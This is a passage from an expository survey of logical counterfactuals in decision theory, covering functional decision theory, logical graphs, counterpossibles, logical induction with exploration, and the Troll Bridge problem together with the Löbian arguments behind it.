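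Proof complexity is the study of the lengths of shortest proofs. In their survey of the field, Fleming and Pitassi discuss which principles are easy or hard to prove. This depends on the proof system. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one to a hole. Its shortest proofs grow exponentially with n in resolution, a simple system common in automated reasoning, but only polynomially in ordinary textbook systems.

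How stronger axioms affect proof length is still a research question. In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) studies when a sound theory can match the stronger theory made by adding a true axiom, meaning that it can efficiently prove that the stronger theory has no contradiction of length n or less. The Busy Beaver function grows faster than any computable function. Monroe shows that if adding some true axiom produces a theory the original can't match, then so does adding the function's exact value at any sufficiently large input.

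Researchers in proof complexity usually treat two systems as equally powerful if translating proofs from one to the other lengthens them at most polynomially. This standard is too coarse to preserve LaVictoire's values: if translation squares the length of the 100-symbol proof and leaves the 900-symbol proof unchanged, the value drops from 0.9 to 900/10,900, or about 0.08. An exponential gap is more robust. In the bounded version of Eisenstat's first problem, one proof grows like log n and the other is longer than n, so for large n, switching to an equally powerful system can't reverse their order or remove the counterexample.

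*A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* treats a proof of length k as an observation at time k, so an observation can influence only later ones. In the discussion that followed, Daniel Satanove objected that this describes an agent that searches all proofs in order of length, and that other agents search more selectively. He suggested delaying every proof of a statement of the form a + b = c by one step, and expected the method to work about as well. He thought the order describes how an agent learns theorems and isn't a property of mathematics.

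Eisenstat agreed that an objective order is implausible. He found it absurd that there would be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. But he didn't think the agent's knowledge could supply the order either. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent has to consider what would follow if something it can plainly see were false, so its beliefs alone don't determine what to hold fixed. He thought further progress would require a richer idea of what an agent is.

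## Surgery on logical dependence and impossible worlds

Provability and proof length both measure what one can derive from supposing that the agent acts differently. An intervention in a causal model relies instead on a record of which things depend on which, and changes only those that depend on the action. With such a record for mathematical facts, an agent could suppose that its own program has a different output without deriving anything from a contradiction.

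### A node for the algorithm

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares this idea with proof search. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. In a causal graph of the game, an arrow runs from each player's action to the payoff, but no arrow joins the two actions, so intervening on one doesn't change the other. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the agent expects a payoff of 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects whatever p is, its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

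Their alternative is a *logical graph*, which adds a node for the output of the program A(). Arrows run from that node to both players' actions. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node to that action, follows the arrows and calculates the expected payoff. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2. Setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

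Soares and Fallenstein don't know how to construct this graph. Even a causal graph has to treat many transistors as a single node called "the agent's action", which is hard if the agent runs on several machines. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds the case of an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. A logical graph also has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. It should use the same node for an algorithm even if it is written in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code.

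Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs two arrows to the opponent's action, one from A() and one from a source of randomness. With these arrows, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. A method that drew arrows only to exact copies would omit the arrow from A(), and the agent would defect.

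The other obstacle is specifying how a change in one algorithm affects the others. This is clear enough when the opponent's program calls A(). But an opponent may use a rough model of A(), so that its choices correlate with the agent's even though A() doesn't appear in its code.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone who could overcome this second obstacle wouldn't need the graph. The world program is itself an algorithm, so a method that works out how A()'s output affects other algorithms would also work out how it affects the payoff. Proof search is an attempt at such a method. But it gives the bad advice described earlier about a program that always outputs Low, and it needs a proof of a definite outcome, which may not exist when chance is involved. Conditional probability doesn't solve this problem, because it is undefined for an action that A() doesn't take. Soares and Fallenstein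 ask which laws of logic a program would violate by outputting something other than what it outputs, and how the violation would affect other programs. They aren't sure that these questions are meaningful.

### Cutting the act or the computation

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a general theory on interventions of this kind. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

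Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. In FDT's terms, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on the function they compute. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris shows, the scribe's notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent considers an action, it imagines changing its function's output and everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed.

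In the graph for Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code, arrows run from the program's output to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction determines whether the opaque box contains the million, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff.

Causal decision theory removes the graph's arrow from the program's output to the act, sets the act directly and leaves the prediction unchanged. Whatever the probability that the box is full, two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so the agent two-boxes and finds the box empty, because the predictor ran the same code.

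FDT cuts at the computation. It sets the program's output, and the change reaches both the act and the prediction. Supposing that the program one-boxes, the box is full, and supposing that it two-boxes, the box is empty. The same method works with a predictor that is right only 99% of the time:

| Where the cut is made | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Two-box |
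| At the computation, perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| At the computation, 99% reliable predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | One-box |

A causal decision theorist defends the first cut by pointing out that the box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this cut describes a world in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

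Provable implication gives the same answer as the second cut, because PA proves from the world program that one-boxing yields a million. The two methods differ when an action is evidence of something that helped cause it. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent smokes, because its graph has no arrow from the program's output to the lesion.

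Eisenstat's first problem has the same structure. In the intuitive graph, the consistency of PA affects the result of the agent's search, which affects its output, and the payoff depends on both the output and the consistency of PA. Setting the output to "risky" changes nothing upstream, so PA stays consistent and the risky action pays 10, whereas PA proves that it pays 0. Surgery gets the intuitive answer only because whoever drew the graph put the consistency of PA upstream of the choice. Someone who believes that the agent controls whether PA is consistent would draw an arrow the other way and get 0.

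FDT also allows the function to take observations as input, in which case the surgery changes the function's output for one particular input. This has a strange result when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and considers two-boxing imagines that it would probably have seen an empty box. Assuming that it would two-box on seeing an empty box, it values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it leaves behind $1,000 that it could pick up. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* names such verdicts and FDT's reliance on counterpossibles as the two main problems for FDT.

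### Which facts depend on the output

Ideally, FDT would have an operator that takes any mathematical sentence, supposes it is true, and returns the probabilities of everything else. For example, it could compute how likely the Riemann Hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define this operator. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the agent is given a finished graph of what depends on its function, and then apply Pearl's intervention to that graph.

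Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. There is no comparable method for inferring dependence between mathematical facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They also leave open whether Pearl's framework can adequately represent such dependence.

The gap matters even in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor doesn't run A(), but a program B() that computes the same function in a different way. The agent's choice now depends on how somebody draws the graph:

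| Nodes for A() and B() | Effect of setting A() | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One shared node | B() changes too | One-box |
| Two nodes, arrow from A() to B() | B() changes too | One-box |
| Two nodes, arrow from B() to A() | B() stays the same | Two-box |
| Two nodes, no arrow | B() stays the same | Two-box |

An experimenter could change one physical variable and see whether another changes too. Here both outputs are mathematical constants, so neither can be changed.

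The usual rules for causal models don't settle the matter either. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* sets out the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's conditions for an equation to represent causal influence correctly. One is that the variables must be distinct enough for every combination of their values to be possible. A bet on a coin meets this condition, because the coin may land either way whether or not the person bets. A() and B() don't meet it, because A() can't one-box while B() two-boxes. Even a single node for A() is a problem, since only one of its values is possible. A logical graph therefore needs its own account of what makes an arrow correct.

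It's hard to say when two programs are "the same computation" and could therefore share a node. Requiring identical code is too strict, because it leaves out B(). Requiring only the same output is too lax, because a program that only prints "one-box" would then share a node with an agent that one-boxes, and nobody thinks that the agent's deliberation controls that program. Similarly, the sums 6,288 + 1,048 and 7,000 + 336 are equal, but it would be odd to say that one depends on the other. For programs that take inputs, one could require the same output for every input. Kocurek represents decision algorithms this way, as functions, but notes that some purposes may need a finer notion, on which different algorithms can compute the same function.

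Provable equality looks like a good compromise, at least for an agent that plays chicken and has a provability oracle. A() and B() share a node if PA can prove from their code that they always agree. The program that only prints "one-box" gets a separate node, because if PA proved that A() agreed with it, PA would also prove that the agent doesn't two-box, and the chicken rule prevents that if PA is sound.

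But this criterion fails in Eisenstat's first problem, where PA proves that the agent takes the risky action if and only if PA is inconsistent. If these two sentences shared a node, setting the output to "risky" would also make PA inconsistent, and the risky action would have a payoff of 0. Surgery would then fail in the same way as provable implication. Provable equality shows that two sentences have the same truth value, but surgery also requires knowing which one depends on the other.

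### Reasoning about a substitute

A later proposal avoids impossible suppositions about the agent by replacing it. The world program takes an agent as input instead of containing a fixed call to A(), so U(X) is the payoff when program X makes the choice. To evaluate an action, the agent constructs a substitute that takes this action in the present situation and otherwise behaves as the agent does. It then looks for a proof of what U returns for that substitute.

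This solves the 5-and-10 problem. The substitute that takes $10 is a constant program, and PA proves in a few lines that U returns 10 for it. PA also proves that U returns 5 for the substitute that takes $5. Neither proof mentions what the real agent does, so a theorem about the real agent's choice can't make either conditional trivially true. The Löbian argument therefore doesn't apply, and the agent's search order doesn't matter.

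A respondent agreed that the method works here, but objected that it is "basically CDT", with causal intervention renamed. It might therefore fail on problems that proof-based agents were designed to solve, such as the absent-minded driver. The proposer answered that the method was only meant to let agents that reason about themselves make very simple decisions, and that other decision theories could use the same construction.

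How far the objection holds depends on how the world program is written. In Newcomb's problem, suppose U(X) runs X once to fill the boxes and again to make the choice. The substitute then replaces X in both places, and the agent one-boxes. If the predictor instead has its own stored copy of the original code, the substitution leaves that copy unchanged, and the agent finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Deciding which parts of the world should receive the substitute is the same task as deciding where the arrows go.

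Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar way of avoiding counterpossibles. An agent could imagine using each decision function on a list and copy the choice of the one that does best. They rejected the idea because the predictor predicts the function that the agent really uses, which is the one that goes through the list. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine that predictions of this function change too, which is the original problem.

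The proposer also conceded that the agent can do badly against an opponent that reads its code. PrudentBot, for example, defects against programs that always cooperate and programs that always defect, and the agent's two substitutes are one of each. The agent therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It defects, and both players get 1, whereas two PrudentBots playing each other get 2 each.

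### Whether all counterpossibles are true

The other approach is to accept that the supposition is impossible and work out what would be true if it held anyway. On the nearest-worlds account, every counterpossible is trivially true, because no possible world makes its "if" clause true. David Lewis and Stalnaker accepted this consequence, and Timothy Williamson has defended it at length.

Daniel Nolan, Graham Priest, Francesco Berto and others hold that some counterpossibles are false. One of Nolan's examples concerns Thomas Hobbes, who repeatedly tried to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared, and false that he would have become King of England. Soares and Fallenstein give a more practically important example. We can work out how the cryptography that protects the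 Internet would fail if P were equal to NP, and our conclusion would still seem correct after somebody proved that P and NP are different.

Williamson thinks that such judgments don't survive reflection. In one of his examples, a man answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7, and later misremembers his answer as "13". The man says, "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right." This seems false, since he answered 11. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. The man gave 0 right answers, so he would have given 1. Williamson thinks this argument is as strong as the obvious one for the opposite conclusion, but harder to notice.

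Berto, Priest and their co-authors reply that the truth of a counterfactual depends on the context in which someone asserts it. Williamson's argument works only if all its steps are true in a single context, and he hasn't shown that they are. His opponents can admit that the steps all hold in some contexts. In a logic lesson, for example, people move freely from "Y follows from X" to "if X were true, Y would be true", and there it may be right to say that anything would be true if 5 + 7 were 13. It doesn't follow that this is right in other conversations.

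If this reply is correct, provable implication is the conditional used in the logic lesson. An agent choosing between left and right needs a different context that keeps fixed how U() turns a choice into a payoff and drops whatever in A() prevents the other choice.

Nolan's account keeps Lewis's definition but allows some of the closest worlds to be impossible. On a generous version, for every set of sentences that can't all be true, there is an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true. There is a world where A() goes right and U() returns 2, and another where A() goes right and U() returns 0. The agent therefore can't work out its payoff from the added worlds alone, because it also needs to know which of them is closer.

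People judge closeness differently depending on the topic. According to the proverb, if wishes were horses, beggars would ride, because wishes would still cost nothing. But one could also say that beggars could no longer afford wishes, because horses are expensive. In conversation, the topic usually makes clear which is meant, but a program comparing two payoffs needs a definition of closeness before it starts.

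### Models of arithmetic and worlds where logic fails

Provable implication relies on non-standard models of PA, which satisfy both classical logic and PA and so are not impossible worlds in this sense. Models of theories too weak to verify a program's run step by step fall between these and worlds where logic fails, because they satisfy logic but some arithmetic is false in them.

| Kind of world | What holds in it | Untaken actions that occur in some such world |
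|---|---|---|
| Non-standard model of PA | Classical logic and all theorems of PA | Those that PA doesn't refute |
| Model of a much weaker theory | Classical logic and some arithmetic | All, if the theory is weak enough |
| Impossible world | Whatever one stipulates | All |

If A() is an ordinary program that halts, only the two lower rows offer a world for the actions it doesn't take.

Using models of PA avoids having to define closeness, but one can't choose what else is true in the models where the agent takes an action. In Eisenstat's first problem, for example, one can't choose whether PA is consistent in those models.

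An impossible world can be more like the real one. In one such world, PA is consistent and the agent's search fails, as in reality, but the agent takes the risky action anyway and gets 10. This world violates the agent's code at a single step, much as an intervention would. Whether it is the closest world depends on how much weight the code has. Nolan suggested in 1997 that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If "possible" means logically possible, his suggestion favours the non-standard models, where the code holds and the risky action yields 0. To get the intuitive answer of 10, one has to treat a world that breaks the laws of arithmetic as closer than a model that satisfies all of PA's axioms.

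### Whether agents need counterpossibles

Kocurek argues that FDT needs counterpossibles only under a strong assumption. The phrase "the agent's algorithm" has two readings, just as "the president could have been taller" may mean that the actual president could have been taller or that a taller person could have been president. "If the agent's algorithm had output two-boxing" may be about the function that the agent actually computes, or about whichever function the agent would have been computing. The "if" clause is mathematically impossible on the first reading but not on the second, because the agent could have had a different algorithm.

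Kocurek thinks the second reading gives FDT's advocates most of what they want. If the agent had used an algorithm that two-boxes, a reliable predictor would have predicted this and left the box empty, so the agent should one-box. Most people don't know what algorithm they use, so when they imagine deciding differently, they have no particular function to hold fixed.

The two readings are equivalent if the agent satisfies *Counterfactual Robustness*, meaning it is certain that it would still be using the same function even if its algorithm had output something else. Kocurek notes that this assumption conflicts with Nolan's suggestion about closeness, because the agent ignores possible worlds where it gets the other output from a different function in favour of impossible worlds where the same function has a different output. Humans rarely satisfy the assumption, though they might after years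 of therapy or a series of brain scans. Kocurek considers it more reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code, which are the agents FDT was designed for.

The agents of provability logic belong to this exceptional group, since A() reasons from its own code. The second reading would also mean losing some of FDT's results. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on different sides of the universe that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species had used a different algorithm, there is no reason to think the other species would have too. The second reading therefore seems to recommend defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma between them, while FDT recommends cooperating.

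Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even for agents that do need counterpossibles. Philosophers have already developed several accounts, some of which add impossible worlds, some of which add nodes for mathematical facts to causal models, and some of which treat a counterpossible as a supposition about what words mean. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, however, and grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument.

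An agent that maximises expected payoff also has to assign probabilities to counterpossibles. Wolfgang Schwarz raised the worry that this breaks the laws of probability. Suppose "X and not X" has probability 1 under some impossible supposition. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so X and "not X" each have probability 1. Their probabilities then add up to 2, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1.

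Kocurek answers by separating the agent's "not" from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent may use "not" in a way that allows both X and "not X" to be true. The theorist, who describes the agent from outside, keeps the classical "not" and uses it to state the laws of probability. The sentence "X and not X" can then have probability 1 in the agent's sense and probability 0 in the theorist's without breaking any of those laws.

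We still need to explain how an agent could find out which counterpossibles are true. Kocurek prefers to treat the supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. To evaluate "if X, then Y", the agent considers other interpretations of its language on which X is true, and checks whether Y is also true on them. There are vastly many possible interpretations, and only a few are reasonable in any given context, so Kocurek admits that "in a sense" the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which graphs or measures of closeness work best in typical situations.

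For the choice between left and right, it is easy to find a reasonable interpretation in which "A()" refers to a program that goes right and the code of U() is unchanged. U() then returns 2. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs B(), the agent must also decide whether to reinterpret "B()". It one-boxes if it does and two-boxes otherwise. Neither the graph nor an account of meaning determines which it should do.

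## Probability in place of proof

An agent might also learn what tends to follow from its actions instead of proving it. It would replace "A provably implies U" with "U is probable given A", and take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory. It suits worlds too complicated for proofs about utility, and it lets the agent weigh a small risk against a large gain.

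The agent has to be uncertain about mathematics, since its own output is a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement can't be less probable than another that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, even without calculating it.

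### Prices for mathematical sentences

Logical induction replaces the laws of probability with a market. Each day, the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language such as that of PA. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a probability. A slow program lists theorems one by one while simulated traders buy and sell shares. The prices count as a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount.

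Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion, and prove that the prices satisfy the laws of probability in the limit. The prices also reflect patterns before any proof appears. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. A logical inductor also learns accurate probabilities for statements about its own current probabilities. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions.

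To make decisions, an agent needs a price for "U given A", which a trader can construct from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of A costs 20 cents and the trader wants to pay 60 cents for U given A. The trader buys one share of "A and U" for 12 cents and 0.6 shares of "not A" for 48 cents. If A and U are both true, the shares pay $1. If A is true and U is false, they pay nothing. If A is false, the trader gets the 60 cents back.

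Because of this refund, a trader loses nothing by betting on false claims about an action that the agent won't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) gives an example with the $5 and $10 bills. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields nothing. The agent trusts the market and takes $5. The bets about $5 were accurate and those about $10 are refunded, so the trader can do the same every day. The other traders are too poor to correct the price. Garrabrant regards this as the same phenomenon as a spurious proof.

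Eisenstat replied that proofs can fix this example. Suppose the inductor respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. Once there is a proof that taking $10 yields 10, no trader can make the conditional price imply anything else. However, he added that the reason to use an inductor is to handle problems where the agent can't find such proofs.

### Exploration and its costs

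The usual fix is to have the agent try every action now and then. Garrabrant's agent takes any action whose probability, as estimated by its inductor, has fallen below a small number ε, say 1%. The bets about $10 are then no longer always void, and the rich trader loses money on them. The agent learns that $10 is better and takes it on all but about 1% of days.

*Troll Bridge* connects the chicken rule to this kind of exploration through a series of rules. An agent can take an action if its theory proves that it won't, if the action's probability is zero, if that probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε. The chicken rule ensures that, for each action, the agent takes it in some model of PA, while exploration gives the agent experience of each action.

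An agent that keeps exploring will eventually do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. In comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant considers a safer agent that has a private source of random bits and hardly ever explores, but simulates worlds where the bits came out differently and learns from those. This works only if nothing in the environment also learns from the simulated worlds. Garrabrant notes that promising the agent that its private bits affect nothing else essentially gives it a causal counterfactual. The designer has already decided what to hold fixed, which the conditional was supposed to determine.

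Another problem is that taking an action to explore can have different results from choosing it. Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking $5. An agent that reliably takes $5 gets about $105. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same whichever bill the agent takes while exploring. Taking $10 therefore always looks $5 better, and the agent ends up taking it almost every time, for little more than $10. Similarly, such an agent learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, because the opponent can't predict the random defections and the agent benefits from them.

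Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already computed. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If b is 1, the agent receives an extra $100 provided the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had b been 0. With an accurate predictor, the payoffs are:

| Policy | b is 0 | b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
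| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if b is 0 and $10 if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent has nothing to gain from the prediction when b is 0, and when b is 1 it can't influence what it would have done if b had been 0. It therefore learns to take $10 in both cases, although before computing b it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Updateless decision theory solves problems like this by choosing a policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned anything. Garrabrant did not know how to do this for facts learned by calculation, because a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to.

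### The troll and the bridge

Eisenstat found a problem that is harder to blame on a lack of experience, and Demski wrote it up in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or wade across, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll blows it up and the payoff is −10.

In the version for proof-based agents, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in the agent's own logic, so crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't. Apart from the payoffs, this is Eisenstat's earlier example about the consistency of PA, so we already know that the agent wades through the stream and that PA proves that crossing yields −10. Here the proof uses Löb's theorem directly. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose, inside PA, that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if PA proves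 that crossing yields 10, so PA proves two different payoffs for crossing and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA also proves that the agent crosses, because the proof that the agent acted on can be checked in PA. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. So PA proves that if PA proves X, then X is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.

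Unlike a proof-based agent, an agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a calculated risk. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will blow up, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes, and therefore probability 1 to everything that PA proves. It follows these rules in order:

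- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of not crossing is 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and don't cross if there is a tie.

The opening rule is a form of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly if this rule is what makes the agent cross. Let X be the same sentence as before:

1. Suppose that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
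2. The agent is certain of X, so unless crossing has probability 0, its expected payoff from crossing is −10. Wading pays 0, so the comparison of payoffs can't have made it cross.
3. The agent must have crossed because crossing had probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
4. So if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing would yield −10, so it doesn't cross. It hasn't weighed any risk. The proof works just as well if the explosion yields only −0.000001, and it works for any probability the agent assigns to having crossed by the opening rule. If the agent crosses when its options tie, the troll can punish crossing on a tie as well. The agent doesn't need to know every theorem, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

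Exploration doesn't help, because the troll can treat a random crossing as another dumb reason. Suppose PA proves that crossing on a certain day yields −10. The agent then crosses that day only if it is exploring or if crossing has probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in either case. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing yields −10. According to Demski, who omits the details, an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, until one day it finds the proof and stops crossing.

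Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, with inconsistency as the lesion, crossing as smoking, and the explosion as cancer. A proof-based agent adds "I cross" to its axioms and works out what follows, while an evidential agent conditions its probabilities on "I cross". Both treat the action as information, so both infer that something must have gone wrong inside them. The agent needs the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule also makes it possible for the agent to cross for a bad reason, and the Löbian proof relies on that possibility.

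### What an agent needs in order to cross

Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) and set out what passing it should require. The agent must respect logic, giving probability 1 to what it has proved and 0 to what it has refuted. Refusing to cross is unreasonable only if the agent refuses whatever its initial beliefs are, since an agent that starts out with serious doubts about PA has a good reason to stay off the bridge. For refusal to be unreasonable, it must also seem that the agent could simply cross and be fine, since refusing would be no fault if the troll punished everybody.

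Loosening the connection between proofs and prices can block the proof. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader can buy any number of shares in a proved sentence without risk, and so can outbid everyone else. A modified inductor limits how many shares each trader can buy. With this limit, a proof that crossing is unsafe may fail to move the price if a rich enough trader bets that crossing is safe, and the agent seems able to go on crossing. Demski finds this kind of solution unprincipled because bringing beliefs closer to logic is normally an improvement, but here it would make the agent perform worse.

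He finds that an agent can pass easily if it has a separate set of counterfactuals. He treats C(y|x), meaning "if x were true, y would be true", as a basic notion that needn't be defined by proofs or probabilities. Its one required axiom is that C(y|x) and x together imply y. Provable implication doesn't satisfy this axiom inside PA. A proof of x → y need not make C(y|x) true, which lets the agent cross. Even supposing that PA proves X, the agent can expect that crossing would yield 10. It then crosses for a good reason and the troll leaves the bridge alone, so PA can't show that X is true if provable, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

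Eisenstat held this view for some time. It treats counterfactuals as subjective, much as probability theory leaves people free to choose their initial probabilities. Demski thinks it is too permissive because it also allows an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. He claims that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that is sure to lose it money. He concludes that the two should agree in real situations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. They may then differ under a supposition such as "PA proves X". At the bridge, both expectations could be 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and since the Löbian proof fails, nothing ever forces them to differ.

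Experience would have to bring about this agreement, and Demski uses a small Newcomb's problem to show why that is difficult. One box contains $1, and the other contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to one-box. Let p be the agent's probability that it will one-box. Two hypotheses compete:

| Hypothesis | Payoff of one-boxing | Payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction doesn't depend on the choice | 10p | 1 + 10p |
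| The prediction depends on the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose that the agent one-boxes and gets $10. Now that p is 1, both hypotheses imply this payoff, but the top one also implies that two-boxing would have paid $11. No observation can refute this. A trader who bet that two-boxing would pay $1 gets no refund, because the bet was on a counterfactual, not a conditional. If most of the market favours the top hypothesis, the trader probably loses the money, even though the bottom hypothesis is always right about the action taken.

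Demski would therefore like conditional bets that, like ordinary ones, are void if their condition is false, but whose price isn't automatically set by a proof that the condition implies the outcome. He would have to give up the formula P(U & A)/P(A) even when A has a positive probability, because a proof of A → U makes that ratio 1. He expects that such an agent would still need the chicken rule. He thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly solved apart from the mathematics, but wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

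### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

A commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doubted that a separate system would help. The commenter argued that the agent must use some system to work out its counterfactuals, and if that system resembles PA, a troll can blow up the bridge when it is inconsistent. The Löbian proof then works inside the new system. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern, and said that his proposal only makes it permissible to cross and doesn't show that refusing is irrational.

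The same commenter thought that refusing to cross the bridge might be right. Nobody has found a faulty step in the agent's proof, so a good method of learning counterfactuals might also have to lead an agent to refuse.

Another commenter objected that, if PA is consistent, one may not suppose that PA proves something absurd about crossing, and offered a parallel "proof" that crossing implies 1 = 2. Demski answered that logic allows any supposition, and that the parallel fails for a different reason. With A for "the agent crosses" and B for "1 = 2", the parallel argument yields only □(A → B) → (A → □B), whereas Löb's theorem requires □(A → B) → (A → B). The step from □B to B is missing, because a proof that 1 = 2 would not make 1 equal 2. In the bridge problem, the troll supplies this step by blowing up the bridge if PA is inconsistent.

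So X is a theorem, but it is still disputed whether the agent should use it to predict what would happen if it crossed. A program that always crosses has no rule about actions of probability 0, so the probabilistic version of the troll never harms it. This shows that a different agent could do better, but not that this agent would have done better by crossing. Demski considers the probabilistic agent's reasoning circular, because nothing apart from the proof suggests that crossing is dumb, let alone with certainty.

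Demski also hoped to compare theories of counterfactuals by whether an agent would keep using its theory if it could modify itself, a property known as *tiling*. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines tiling in general. Earlier researchers studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that they tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected payoff, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Probability therefore seems to help an agent trust its future self, even though an agent that gives every proved sentence probability 1 still fails at the bridge because of Löb's theorem.
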